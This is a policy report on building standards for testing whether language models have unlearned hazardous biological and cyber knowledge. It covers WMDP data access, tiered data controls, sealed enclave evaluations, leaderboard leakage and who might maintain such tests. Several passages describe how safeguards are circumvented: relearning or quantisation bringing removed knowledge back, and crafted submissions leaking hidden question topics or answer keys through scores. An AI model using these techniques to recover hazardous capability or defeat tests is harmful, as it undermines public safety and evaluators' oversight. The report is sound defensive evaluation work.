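Researchers have to request the biology forget corpus. In November 2025, the request form from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which led the work on WMDP, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that contributed to it, asked for

- the applicant's name, email address and institutional affiliations
- the names and affiliations of all collaborators who might have access, including the principal investigator for academic researchers
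- agreement not to pass the corpus to anyone else without explicit permission

The corpus consists of papers from PubMed, so its contents are already published. The restriction mainly protects the selection, which shows what biosecurity experts found relevant. Because of the restriction, a paper can't attach its forget corpus for readers to check. Readers have to apply for their own copy, which may be a different version. CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark*, a list of the released files, shows updates to both the biology and the cybersecurity forget corpus in May 2025, more than a year after the first release. An update may change only a file's description, but a paper should still give the date of its copy.

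The list contains no forget corpus for chemistry, so *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* left chemistry out of its tests. The 408 chemistry questions can still measure what a model knows. They also show that unlearning one hazard does little to remove knowledge of another. After using RMU to unlearn biology and cybersecurity, Li and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B's chemistry score was unchanged at 45.8% and Yi-34B's had fallen only from 58.6% to 55.4%. Teams that want to unlearn chemistry have to assemble their own corpora, so their experiments will differ at least in the data used.

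### Ways to share less than everything

Organisers have several options between publishing all the data and publishing none. The table compares six, which a standard could also combine.

| | Who sees the data | What outsiders can reproduce | What can leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public proxy | Everyone | The whole experiment | Hints about which topics matter | Expert time, and a gap between the proxy and the hazard |
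| Synthetic corpus | Everyone, if the organisers publish the text | The whole experiment with the text, a rough copy with only the prompts | Any hazardous detail the generating model knows | Little money, but experts must still check the text |
| Vetted access | Approved researchers | Nothing, unless they get approval too | Copies that recipients pass on | Reviews and delays |
| Tiered rules | More people at lower tiers, fewer at higher ones | Work on the lower tiers | Data that someone put in too low a tier | Classification, enforcement and secure computers |
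| Private expert-written test | The organisation that holds it | Nothing, though the holder can repeat a test | Questions that pass through a company's servers | Expert time, both to write and to run the test |
| Sealed evaluation | Only the owner of the data | Nothing, but they can verify that a score is genuine | A little with each score, or everything if the seal breaks | Slow or specialised computing |

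A team can share a synthetic corpus by publishing its prompts and letting others generate the text. But the generating model's developer may change or withdraw it, so the organisers should fix and publish one version of the text. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* shows that replacing the expert corpus with generated textbooks often changed which method came first. Synthetic text may also have to stay secret, because if a model could write a precise and complete corpus on a weapon, publishing it would be as dangerous as publishing one by human experts.

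Vetted access lets researchers use the real data. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for deciding which biological questions a model should refuse, recommends removing the most dangerous content from training data and having models refuse it to everyone except researchers who test whether the removal worked. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could see a less dangerous category, and the benchmark's harmless content would stay open to everyone. Researchers who evaluate unlearning would need the same kind of exception. According to *BioTIER*, other fields already verify users through their institutions, but nobody has done so systematically for AI biosecurity.

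Checking applicants may take up to 30 days, according to Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, a form for scientists who want to use restricted keywords or sequences on its biology platform. Someone also has to pay for the checks. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the security nonprofit NTI, recommends that funders offer cheap or free computing to developers who follow such procedures. Such support could also work for unlearning, since small academic groups publish many of the methods and are the least able to pay for secure systems.

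### Biosecurity data levels

Tiered rules reserve the strictest controls for the most dangerous data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs):

| Level | Data that could teach a model about | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
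| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users, with hardware keys and watermarks |
| BDL-3 | Certain traits of viruses that are likely to infect humans | Approved uses, with secure research environments |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Pre-screened users, with secure research environments and the closest tracking |

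They base the proposal on experiments with biological models, which learn from genetic and protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Developers left certain viruses out of the training data for two such models, ESM3 and Evo 2, and both did worse on tasks about viruses. But after some members of the group fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, it improved at predicting sequences from other such viruses. If the data stay online, other people can therefore restore what a developer left out. Jassi Pannu, one of the framework's authors, argues in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to the data, but that nobody should post the data anonymously.

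The levels would not directly cover WMDP, because Bloomfield and colleagues want to govern newly created data and WMDP's biology corpus contains published papers. Axios also reports that the concern is about specialised biological models, not off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT or Claude. A standard for unlearning could still borrow the structure. Code, scores and proxy questions could be open, a selected forget corpus could go to vetted researchers, and a precise one could stay in a secure environment.

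One proposed control is to hide a different identifier in each copy of the data so that investigators can trace a leak. Each team would then train on a slightly different forget corpus, though this may have little effect on results. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* found that rewriting the biology corpus with a watermark barely changed the scores of RMU and NPO, but it tested only one model.

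Bloomfield and colleagues treat their levels as hypotheses. They assume that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially important for dangerous capabilities, but some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach works widely, the lower levels would need stricter rules. Jaime Yassif writes in an article for NTI that it is also an open question whether controls should cover only human pathogens or a broader range of data.

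Broader rules would have greater drawbacks. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) supports tiered governance in general but asks how the levels would have worked early in that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. This helps only if officials act quickly, which they don't always do. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and scientists complain that some decisions seem arbitrary. The proposal therefore includes guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a related article in *Science*, recommends that governments reassess the restrictions regularly and keep them narrow.

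### Private virology tests

SecureBio writes tests and publishes the scores but not the questions. Its Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on practical laboratory work, some with images, and excludes overtly hazardous material. Its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work on a few kinds of virus that experts consider especially open to misuse. In April 2026, SecureBio gave these and two other tests to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model scored 52.0% on the virology test and 64.7% on the human pathogen test. It outperformed every human expert who had taken the virology test, though experts often answer only some of the questions.

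SecureBio has several rules to stop companies from training on its tests or tuning models to them:

- It keeps some tasks that it shares with nobody, and checks whether models do worse on them than on the rest.
- It puts canary strings in the tests. These are unique pieces of text that help to show whether a document has leaked.
- It doesn't give companies the solutions to its private tests.
- It reports only summary scores, so a developer can't work on individual tasks.
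- It forbids companies to train on any part of its tests.

These rules would suit an unlearning standard well. When SecureBio tests a commercial model that runs on the company's servers, the company can record the questions. Most unlearning research uses open models, which the holder of a test can run on its own machines without sharing the questions.

Publishing only summaries makes small differences between models' scores harder to judge. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's virology score with a margin of 0.3 points. This margin probably reflects repeated runs on the same questions, since sampling 322 questions would by itself give a standard error of almost 3 points. Comparing two models question by question on the same test is much more precise than comparing their overall scores, but outsiders can't do it without the individual results. The holder of those results should make the comparison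 and publish the margin of error for the difference.

Refusals also make scores hard to compare. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the human-pathogen questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Both scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, but each answered a different set. An unlearned model that refuses or produces nonsense would be just as hard to compare. The report should give the refusal rate, the score on answered questions, and the score with refusals counted as wrong.

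Private tests also change. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on the 107 text-only questions in a July 2026 release of the virology test, which it calls VCT-V2, and on the 100 text-only questions in that month's release of the human-pathogen test. Readers can't compare its virology result with GPT-5.5's 52.0%, which covers 322 questions, some with images, from an earlier version. The report does state the release and the number of questions, which many papers on WMDP leave out. SecureBio runs a public dashboard with scores for models from nine companies, and results from a single evaluator are easier to compare than results from different reports.

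The current virology test may be too hard for unlearning research, because Zephyr-7B and similar small models would probably score so low before unlearning that a drop would be hard to measure. A standard would need private questions that the base model can often answer, and private questions on harmless biology to show what other knowledge unlearning removed.

### Taking the model to the data

In a sealed evaluation, the data stay in one place and the model or code goes to them. Medical researchers already work this way in trusted research environments such as OpenSAFELY in England, where approved users send their code to patient records and get back only results that someone has checked. Bloomfield and colleagues want similar environments for dangerous biological data, with no inbound internet connection and a biosecurity check on everything that leaves.

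One of their rules would bar anyone from exporting the raw weights of models trained on high-hazard content, which would be awkward for unlearning. Unlearning methods train on hazardous content in order to remove it, and comparing the weights before and after could reveal something about the text. Under this rule, a team could get a score for its method but could not export the unlearned model. Other researchers could not attack that model on their own computers either, although such attacks have exposed many of the weaknesses in existing methods.

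The operator of a trusted research environment can usually see the data. Hardware can keep even the operator out. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype around a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a protected part of a computer whose memory the rest of the machine can't read. It works as follows:

1. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement of which software is running.
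2. The model's owner and the test's owner each check the statement. Each then encrypts their own files and sends them in, so neither sees the other's.
3. The enclave decrypts the files, runs the test and produces one overall score.
4. It publishes the score with a signed record that contains a digital fingerprint of the model and of the test. Changing either file would change its fingerprint.

Anyone can then verify a particular model's score on a particular test. Different test fingerprints would show that two results come from different tests, which is often unclear in papers on WMDP.

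The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on three ordinary benchmarks, and it was slow and expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same kind of processor without one, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 leaves out the cost of the enclave itself. A short test would still be affordable, since running all 1,273 WMDP biology questions at 150 tokens each would cost around $11. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on newer graphics processors to cost as little as five times the normal price.

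Unlearning inside the enclave would be much harder than testing, because training needs more memory and memory was already short. To fit the model in, Schnabl and colleagues had to store its parameters with 4 bits each. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision version on a graphics processor, though some of the loss came from answers that the program couldn't read. Dorna and colleagues found that such compression can also bring back some of what a model seemed to have forgotten, so a sealed test should use the model in the form that its developers would release.

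Researchers disagree on how far to trust the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues accept that everyone must trust its manufacturer, and suggest repeating the test on hardware from several manufacturers. Repeating the test makes a false score less likely but a leak more likely, because one broken enclave is enough to expose the data. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that keeping sensitive data hidden durably during research may be very difficult or impossible. For the most dangerous material, an enclave in a guarded building with no outside connection would be safer than a commercial cloud service.

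### A sealed test for unlearning

An unlearning standard could combine these safeguards with the hidden data that the organisers of the two earlier competitions used. One version would work like this:

1. The organisers publish everything a team needs for development: a base model, a proxy forget corpus, a retain corpus, practice tests, a tuning budget and the scoring formula. WMDP could be the proxy, with its biology corpus still available on request.
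2. They prepare the hidden tests. The forget test contains sensitive questions by experts. One retain test covers general knowledge, and another covers harmless subjects close to the hazard. The organisers publish the number of questions in each and a fingerprint of each file.
3. Each team unlearns the base model with the public corpora and submits the finished model.
4. The sealed machine runs the original model and the submitted one on the same hidden tests. It shuffles the questions and the answer options each time.
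5. The machine publishes a forget score rounded to the nearest five points, and whether the model passed the minimum on each retain test. It releases no individual answers, error messages or running times.
6. At the end of the year, the organisers run each team's chosen model once on a second hidden test, and publish the final results with their margins of error.

This version repeats the experiment with the 122 withheld questions, using many methods instead of one, to measure whether unlearning a public proxy also removes the sensitive knowledge. It requires no hazardous training text, so teams can keep and publish their models.

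A stricter version would have teams submit code, which the machine would run on a hidden and more precise forget corpus. This would show how well a method works with the right data, but it would require training inside the sealed machine. It would also hide the data that most strongly affect the result, so if a method did badly, its inventors couldn't tell whether the method or the corpus was the cause. The version with a public corpus should come first because it costs less and other researchers would learn more from it.

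In both versions, the machine can also run a test that would be irresponsible in the open. It can fine-tune a copy of the submitted model on hazardous text, measure how much hazardous knowledge returns, and delete the copy. A model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text could be tested the same way as a control. This test requires enough secure computing power for training, as does unlearning on a hidden corpus.

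Hidden questions are hard to correct because outsiders cannot read them. Researchers found the flaws in WMDP by reading its questions and looking for shortcuts. The organisers of a hidden test should therefore run the known checks and publish the results, including the score from always picking the longest answer and the score of a model that sees only the answer options. Independent experts with clearance to read the questions should look for flaws that these checks miss.

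### Why every published score leaks something

Hidden questions become less useful when teams can resubmit after seeing their scores. A team can keep the changes that raised its score, including those that helped only by luck. After many rounds, the model fits that particular test better than the subject it represents. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) study this problem in machine-learning competitions, where organisers usually round the scores or limit how often a team may submit, and they call these remedies poorly understood.

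The effect can be large on a small test. Suppose a team submits 20 models that all have a true accuracy of 31% on 122 hidden questions. If the models' errors are independent, the lowest score will on average be about 8 points below the true accuracy, so the team's best result would appear to be 23%, which is below random guessing. With 1,000 questions, the gap would be less than 3 points. Models from one team usually make similar errors, which reduces the effect, but a leaderboard that shows each team's best score would still favor the teams that submit the most models.

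A dishonest team could also try to work out the answers from repeated test scores. A test with 122 questions has 123 possible scores, so each exact score reveals at most log₂ 123 ≈ 6.9 bits of information. The full answer key contains 122 × 2 = 244 bits. To be certain of recovering it, a team would need at least 36 exact scores, or at least 244 results if the organisers publish only a pass or fail. Rounding the scores therefore slows the leak but does not prevent it. Shuffling the questions and options protects against programs that store answers by position.

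For hazard data, leaking the content of the questions is worse than leaking the answers. Someone could submit a model built to do badly whenever the test mentions a certain topic, and learn from the score whether the topic is there. Each score leaks only a few bits, which is far too little to copy a laboratory protocol but enough to learn which topics the experts worry about. The organisers can make this attack harder by accepting only standard model files, inspecting unusual submissions and verifying each team's identity.

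Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the team sees that previous best again, so it can't learn from small changes. They proved that this limits overfitting even when teams adapt to the feedback, and tested it on real submissions to a Kaggle competition.

The Ladder is weaker against people with many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) estimates that with M accounts, keeping the error within ε takes a number of questions proportional to M/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ten times as many accounts therefore need ten times as many questions, and halving the error needs eight times as many. If the omitted factors were 1, 122 questions and a single account would give an error of about 20 points. The guarantee would be nearly worthless for a test that small, so the organisers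 would have to rely on allowing very few submissions.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) finds that the Ladder still leaks some information and proposes adding randomness to the scores. The organisers draw many random samples from the test, in which the same item can appear more than once, and publish the average score. This makes it harder for an attacker to see the effect of a small change, but it also makes honest teams' scores less precise, which matters when the best methods are only a few points apart.

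Limits on submissions also make it hard to trace a whole tradeoff curve, because that requires testing many settings. If each setting counted as a submission, the hidden test would soon be worthless. Teams could instead submit a series of models, from light to heavy unlearning, as one entry. The sealed machine would test them all and publish only the retained ability at one or two levels of forgetting that the organisers fixed in advance.

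## Who could set and maintain a standard?

Somebody would have to write the hidden questions for a sealed test, keep them secret, set the levels of forgetting and decide which submissions to accept. No organisation appears to do this for the removal of hazardous knowledge, though several do parts of it for other tests. Two AI companies' recent agreements with outside evaluators show what can go wrong when the evidence is secret.

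### The jobs

Running a standard involves at least six jobs, which call for different people.

- Define the target. Someone has to decide which knowledge is hazardous and which neighbouring knowledge is harmless, and set the minimum retain scores. This takes virologists and security specialists, and also some claim to act for the people who would lose useful knowledge.
- Hold the secret data. The holder needs secure computers, vetted staff and legal cover for keeping material that could help someone build a weapon.
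- Fix versions. Every change to a corpus, question or scoring program needs a number and a date. This is the cheapest job on the list, and WMDP still went through a major revision under an unchanged title.
- Run the tests, with the same code and machines for every team.
- Settle disputes, for example when a team believes that the organisers broke its code or that a hidden question has the wrong answer.
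- Retire stale tests once methods have adapted to them or questions have leaked.

Some of these jobs conflict, because people who wrote a test have a reason to keep it in use and people who run it have a reason to deny running it badly. A single organisation could still do most of the jobs if someone else handled complaints and decided when to retire the test.

### Benchmark authors and MLCommons

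The researchers who build benchmarks know the subject best and can act fastest. Dorna and colleagues put three benchmarks into one library without waiting for a committee. But benchmark builders often have their own removal methods to test, as Li and colleagues did when they published the WMDP benchmark and the RMU method in the same paper. Benchmark builders also can't require other researchers to use their work, and research grants seldom pay for years of maintenance.

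The developers of a test can hand it over to a neutral organization. Anthropic, for example, gave Petri, its open-source tool for testing how models behave, to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Clauday's blog post *Anthropic Hands Petri to Meridian Labs* argues that every result Petri produced about Anthropic's own models was suspect while Anthropic owned it. The same reasoning applies to a hazard benchmark whose owners also publish unlearning methods.

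MLCommons, an industry consortium, has run shared tests for years. The best known, MLPerf, measures how fast computers train and run AI models. MLPerf has a closed division, in which all entrants use the same model, and an open division, in which they may change it. Entrants review each other's results before publication, and every round has a version number.

An unlearning standard could copy this almost directly. A closed division would fix the base model, both corpora and the tuning budget, so that readers could attribute a difference in scores to the method. An open division would let teams bring a better forget corpus, and readers would not confuse its scores with those from the closed division. *RepSelect* builds its forget corpus from the test questions, so it would not qualify for the closed division and might not qualify for the open one either.

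MLCommons also runs AILuminate, which tests whether chatbots give harmful answers. Developers get a practice set of prompts while the official ones stay hidden, so the consortium already knows how to keep a test secret. However, AILuminate can't measure unlearning, because a model that retains hazardous knowledge but refuses to provide it would score well. MLCommons has no unlearning benchmark. Its members include companies whose products it tests, and it has no special standing to hold weapons-related material.

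### Government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. CAISI has published more on benchmark practice than most of the other candidates. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to testing language models with automated benchmarks. According to the request, consistent practices for making such tests valid and reproducible are only beginning to emerge.

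NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* announced a companion report on the statistics of benchmark results. That report could help unlearning researchers, since many unlearning papers claim wins of a point or less. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) covers an earlier draft on how developers should manage the risk that people misuse their models. All of this guidance is voluntary, and none of it is a standard for unlearning. Researchers could follow good general practice for benchmarks and still choose a retain corpus that nobody else uses.

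NIST also started a testing programme in July 2026, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), that closely resembles the sealed half of an unlearning standard. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST supplies blind data, common metrics and the scoring (Defense One, 2026). The data are only for testing. The secrecy is meant to give more objective results than public benchmarks allow, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The first tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so NIST would have to add tests of text, and probably more security, before the programme could take on hazardous knowledge.

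Governments have expertise that researchers can't easily match. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits them with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. The experts who know which biology questions are too sensitive to publish often work for a government or hold a clearance from one. But CAISI's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, so it would need another agency for classified material.

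CAISI's main weakness is political. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the government changed its name and mission. The April 2026 Transformer newsletter *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that CAISI was about to get another new director. A benchmark needs years of continuity to be useful, and no director can promise that the next one will maintain it.

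The UK AI Security Institute has the strongest record on this subject. Several of its researchers worked with O'Brien and colleagues on *Deep Ignorance*, a study of models trained on filtered text. It also created Inspect, a widely used open-source program for running evaluations. It has not turned this work into an unlearning standard. If it ran one, it would have a mild conflict of interest, because its researchers helped develop data filtering, the main alternative to unlearning. It could address this by letting someone else score the filtered models.

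The two institutes belong to an international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 the network's guide to good practice was on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute. The guide (NAAIMES, 2026) leaves out how to build an evaluation, how to interpret the results, and tests in which people try to break a model's safeguards. These limits are sensible for a first document that many governments had to accept, but they exclude most of what unlearning researchers disagree about, such as which questions to ask, what a score of 25% means, and whether a relearning attack has recovered old knowledge or taught the model something new.

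The network would be more useful for making sure a test gives the same results wherever it is run. If the British and American institutes each ran the same ten models on the same sealed questions, they would find out whether their scores agree before anyone relied on them.

### Standards committees and the European Union

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint AI committee of the two main international standards organisations, has published standards on managing AI systems and on measuring the performance of classifiers, but does not appear to have one on unlearning. Its members, national standards bodies, vote on drafts, and a standard typically takes about three years to produce. That would be too slow for each new version of a test that needs revising, as WMDP did.

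IEEE, the engineering association, has a similar procedure. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, a committee that decides to start a project must submit an authorisation request within six months, announce the project to people who may want to take part, and organise the technical work. Anyone who can interest a committee could therefore start a project on unlearning. IEEE's AI committee already works on language models. IEEE SA (2025) records a recommendation to approve a changed plan for P3458, a standard for platforms that manage specialised models. That standard has little to do with removing knowledge, and IEEE does not appear to have a project on the subject.

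Both organisations would be well placed to write down a procedure after researchers have settled it, because companies and regulators around the world recognise what they publish. Neither would be a natural holder of hazard data, but they could require a paper to name its corpora, versions, tuning budget and stopping rule without seeing any dangerous questions.

The EU AI Office is the only candidate with legal power. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The code of practice for such models, published in July 2025, includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those that developers of the most capable models must assess. It lists filtering training data as one possible safeguard, but it doesn't specify a test for whether knowledge has been removed, so two developers could both report removing hazardous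 biological knowledge and mean different things.

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, are writing technical standards to support the Act. Their work mostly concerns high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and includes no unlearning standard. The AI Office could act sooner by stating which public protocol it accepts as evidence under the code, but it would first need a suitable protocol.

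### Industry and biosecurity groups

The Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, publishes guidance on how developers test for dangerous capabilities, including biological ones. It could get its members to agree on a procedure quickly, and they have the computing power to run it. However, it has not published an unlearning benchmark, and it depends on funding from the companies, which would benefit from a lenient standard. Its best role would be to supply computing power and technical advice without a vote on the scoring rule.

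Biosecurity organisations are much better placed to write the questions. SecureBio runs private virology tests, and together with CAIS it handles requests for WMDP's biology forget corpus. Neither has published a full protocol that would make unlearning results comparable, and expertise in biology does not cover cybersecurity or chemistry. SecureBio also works for developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names it as one of the company's evaluators. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, which is a sensible minimum for a standard too.

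Whether a nonprofit can keep hazard data safe is less certain. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it calls both incidents near-misses and has increased its spending on security. The incidents do not mean that METR is worse protected than similar organisations. It is a well-known evaluator with professional security advice, and a university group storing weapons questions would probably protect them less well.

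The table compares the candidates. The entries are judgements from what each body does now.

| | Authority | Holding hazard data | Independence from developers | Skill in unlearning | Speed | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark authors | Other researchers' goodwill | Limited | Varies, and many have their own methods | High | Fast | Short grants |
| MLCommons | Agreement among members | Limited | Partial | Some | Regular rounds | Members |
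| CAISI | Government, voluntary | Good, with other agencies | Good | Mostly general evaluation | Moderate | US budget |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government, voluntary | Good | Good | High | Moderate to fast | UK budget |
| International network | What members adopt | Through members | Good | Shared | Slow | Members |
| ISO/IEC and IEEE | Wide recognition | None | Companies take part | Low | Years | Members and sales |
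| EU AI Office | Legal | Possible through contractors and member states | Good | Would have to buy it in | Moderate | EU budget |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its members only | Its members hold their own | Poor | High | Fast | Developers |
| Biosecurity organisations | Reputation | Practised, for biology | Varies | High for questions, less for methods | Fast | Grants and contracts |

No body in the table does well on every criterion. Those with the most expertise in unlearning mostly lack authority, and the one with legal power would have to hire experts.

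### What outside evaluators may publish

A body that tests models in secret has to persuade people who can't see the evidence. Companies and evaluators ran into this problem in late 2026.

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access similar to that of its own risk teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR may publish its findings and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories of sensitive information, but it decides what falls into them.

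METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much redaction can remove. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the report that was not public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and could disclose whether its findings depended heavily on redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly. METR itself found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

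OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them have described their terms in detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms from Apollo.

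| | Access | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to the company's own risk teams | Material in preset categories, as Anthropic judges them | Publish findings without a veto |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Report which requests OpenAI declined and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |
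| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training checkpoints and data | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Explain how redactions affect the conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

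Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the access OpenAI gives outside evaluators falls well short of what Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised in September. For example, if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI answered that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions, which is at least a start on a standard for embedded evaluations.

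Some of these terms would suit an unlearning standard. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, equipment and workspace but does not otherwise pay it. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. A team whose model fails a sealed test should likewise be able to appeal to someone who can read the hidden questions. Any agreement should also give the evaluator the right to say that a conclusion rests partly on evidence it can't share.

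Other terms would harm a shared standard. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who will assess it, which in a competition would let an entrant approve its own judges. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That is reasonable for a security hole, but on a leaderboard it would give one team an extra round of tuning.

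Most of these restrictions protect commercial secrets, so an unlearning standard that tests open models needs them much less. Only the hazard data has to stay hidden. The rules could therefore let the holder of the data withhold questions and answers, and give the developer no right to redact a score. Closed commercial models would be harder to include, because a company that wanted one tested would probably ask for the same terms as in the table. The standard's maintainers could list that model's result separately.

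Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection to secret evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Companies seldom make structured claims that an auditor could check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. She therefore thinks it is too early to audit such claims.

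The objection is strong against verdicts on a company's overall risk. It is weaker against a sealed test of forgetting, because a second laboratory can check a definite claim, such as "this model scores below 30% on these 1,000 questions and above 55% on those", by running the same files. But the objection applies fully to the choice of questions. If only cleared experts can see what counts as hazardous, outsiders have to trust their judgment, which is a good reason to keep the sealed part of a standard small and everything else public.

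### Fields that already keep the test secret

Besides AITE, NIST has tested face-recognition software this way for many years. Developers submit compiled software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers never see. NIST limits how often each developer may submit and publishes detailed results under the developer's name. A government agency can keep test material secret, accept entries from competing companies and still publish results that others can use. However, a leaked weapons question could do much wider harm than a leaked photograph, which harms someone's privacy.

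Chemical weapons inspection is closer in subject. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) relies on a network of laboratories to analyse samples from suspected attacks. To join the network and stay in it, a laboratory has to pass regular proficiency tests on samples whose contents it isn't told. One laboratory prepares the samples and another evaluates the answers, under the OPCW's supervision. An unlearning standard could divide the work similarly, with one group writing the hidden questions and another running the models, so that each could catch the other's mistakes.

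The OPCW can change its samples for every test because the skill it measures stays the same. Hidden questions cost more to replace but are still affordable. WMDP's questions cost around $50 each, so 1,000 new ones would cost about $50,000 at that rate. Cleared experts may charge more, and the retain tests need questions too. Even so, writing a new test every year or two would probably cost less than the staff and secure machines needed to run it.

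### An open community standard

Most parts of this design already exist. Xu and colleagues have proposed reporting rules, Thaker and colleagues have asked for stated threat models and hidden formats, and OpenUnlearning has code and a leaderboard. Someone would still have to combine them into a numbered protocol with fixed corpora, a tuning budget and a selection rule. MLCommons or a group of universities could do this, although nobody appears to have proposed either.

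The case for an open standard on open models is that outsiders can check everything, as they did when they found the "college" shortcut and the UNDIAL mistakes. It would also be cheap, and a first version could be ready within months. Such a standard would address two problems raised by Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. EconoTimes quotes her as saying that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare and that reproducing a test may require a model's weights.

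A standard with public questions can't include the most sensitive knowledge, so it wouldn't test whether success on a proxy carries over to the real hazard. Researchers would tune their methods to the questions. Its use would also be voluntary, so a team whose method did badly could go back to choosing its own corpora.

### A government-held test

CAISI or the UK institute could keep the corpora and questions, run every submission and publish the scores. AITE and the face-recognition tests already work this way. This report infers from the agencies' existing work that they could extend these programmes to unlearning, but neither government has announced a plan to do so.

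A government could test models with questions that no one else is allowed to have. Its laboratory would have no removal method to promote, or could keep staff who do have one away from the scoring. The government could also fund the work without relying on developers. Some companies might cooperate without a law, since Anthropic and others have promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

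If a government laboratory kept the questions private, outsiders couldn't look for flaws in them, so a bad question could go uncorrected for years. Officials might also classify results that other researchers need. Unlearning research is international, but an American or British laboratory might be unable to accept submissions from some countries. If the laboratory lost its funding, the questions and all the past results might be lost too.

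### A public protocol with a sealed hazard test

The split design gives the public part to an open group and only the sensitive questions to a government. It has precedents in AILuminate, which has practice prompts and hidden official ones, and in the tiered rules Bloomfield and colleagues proposed for biological data. Applying the design to unlearning, with the division of work below, is this report's inference.

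| Job | Who could do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Define the target and the floors | A panel of biosecurity and security experts, working scientists and public representatives | The people who lose knowledge and those who face the risk should both have a say |
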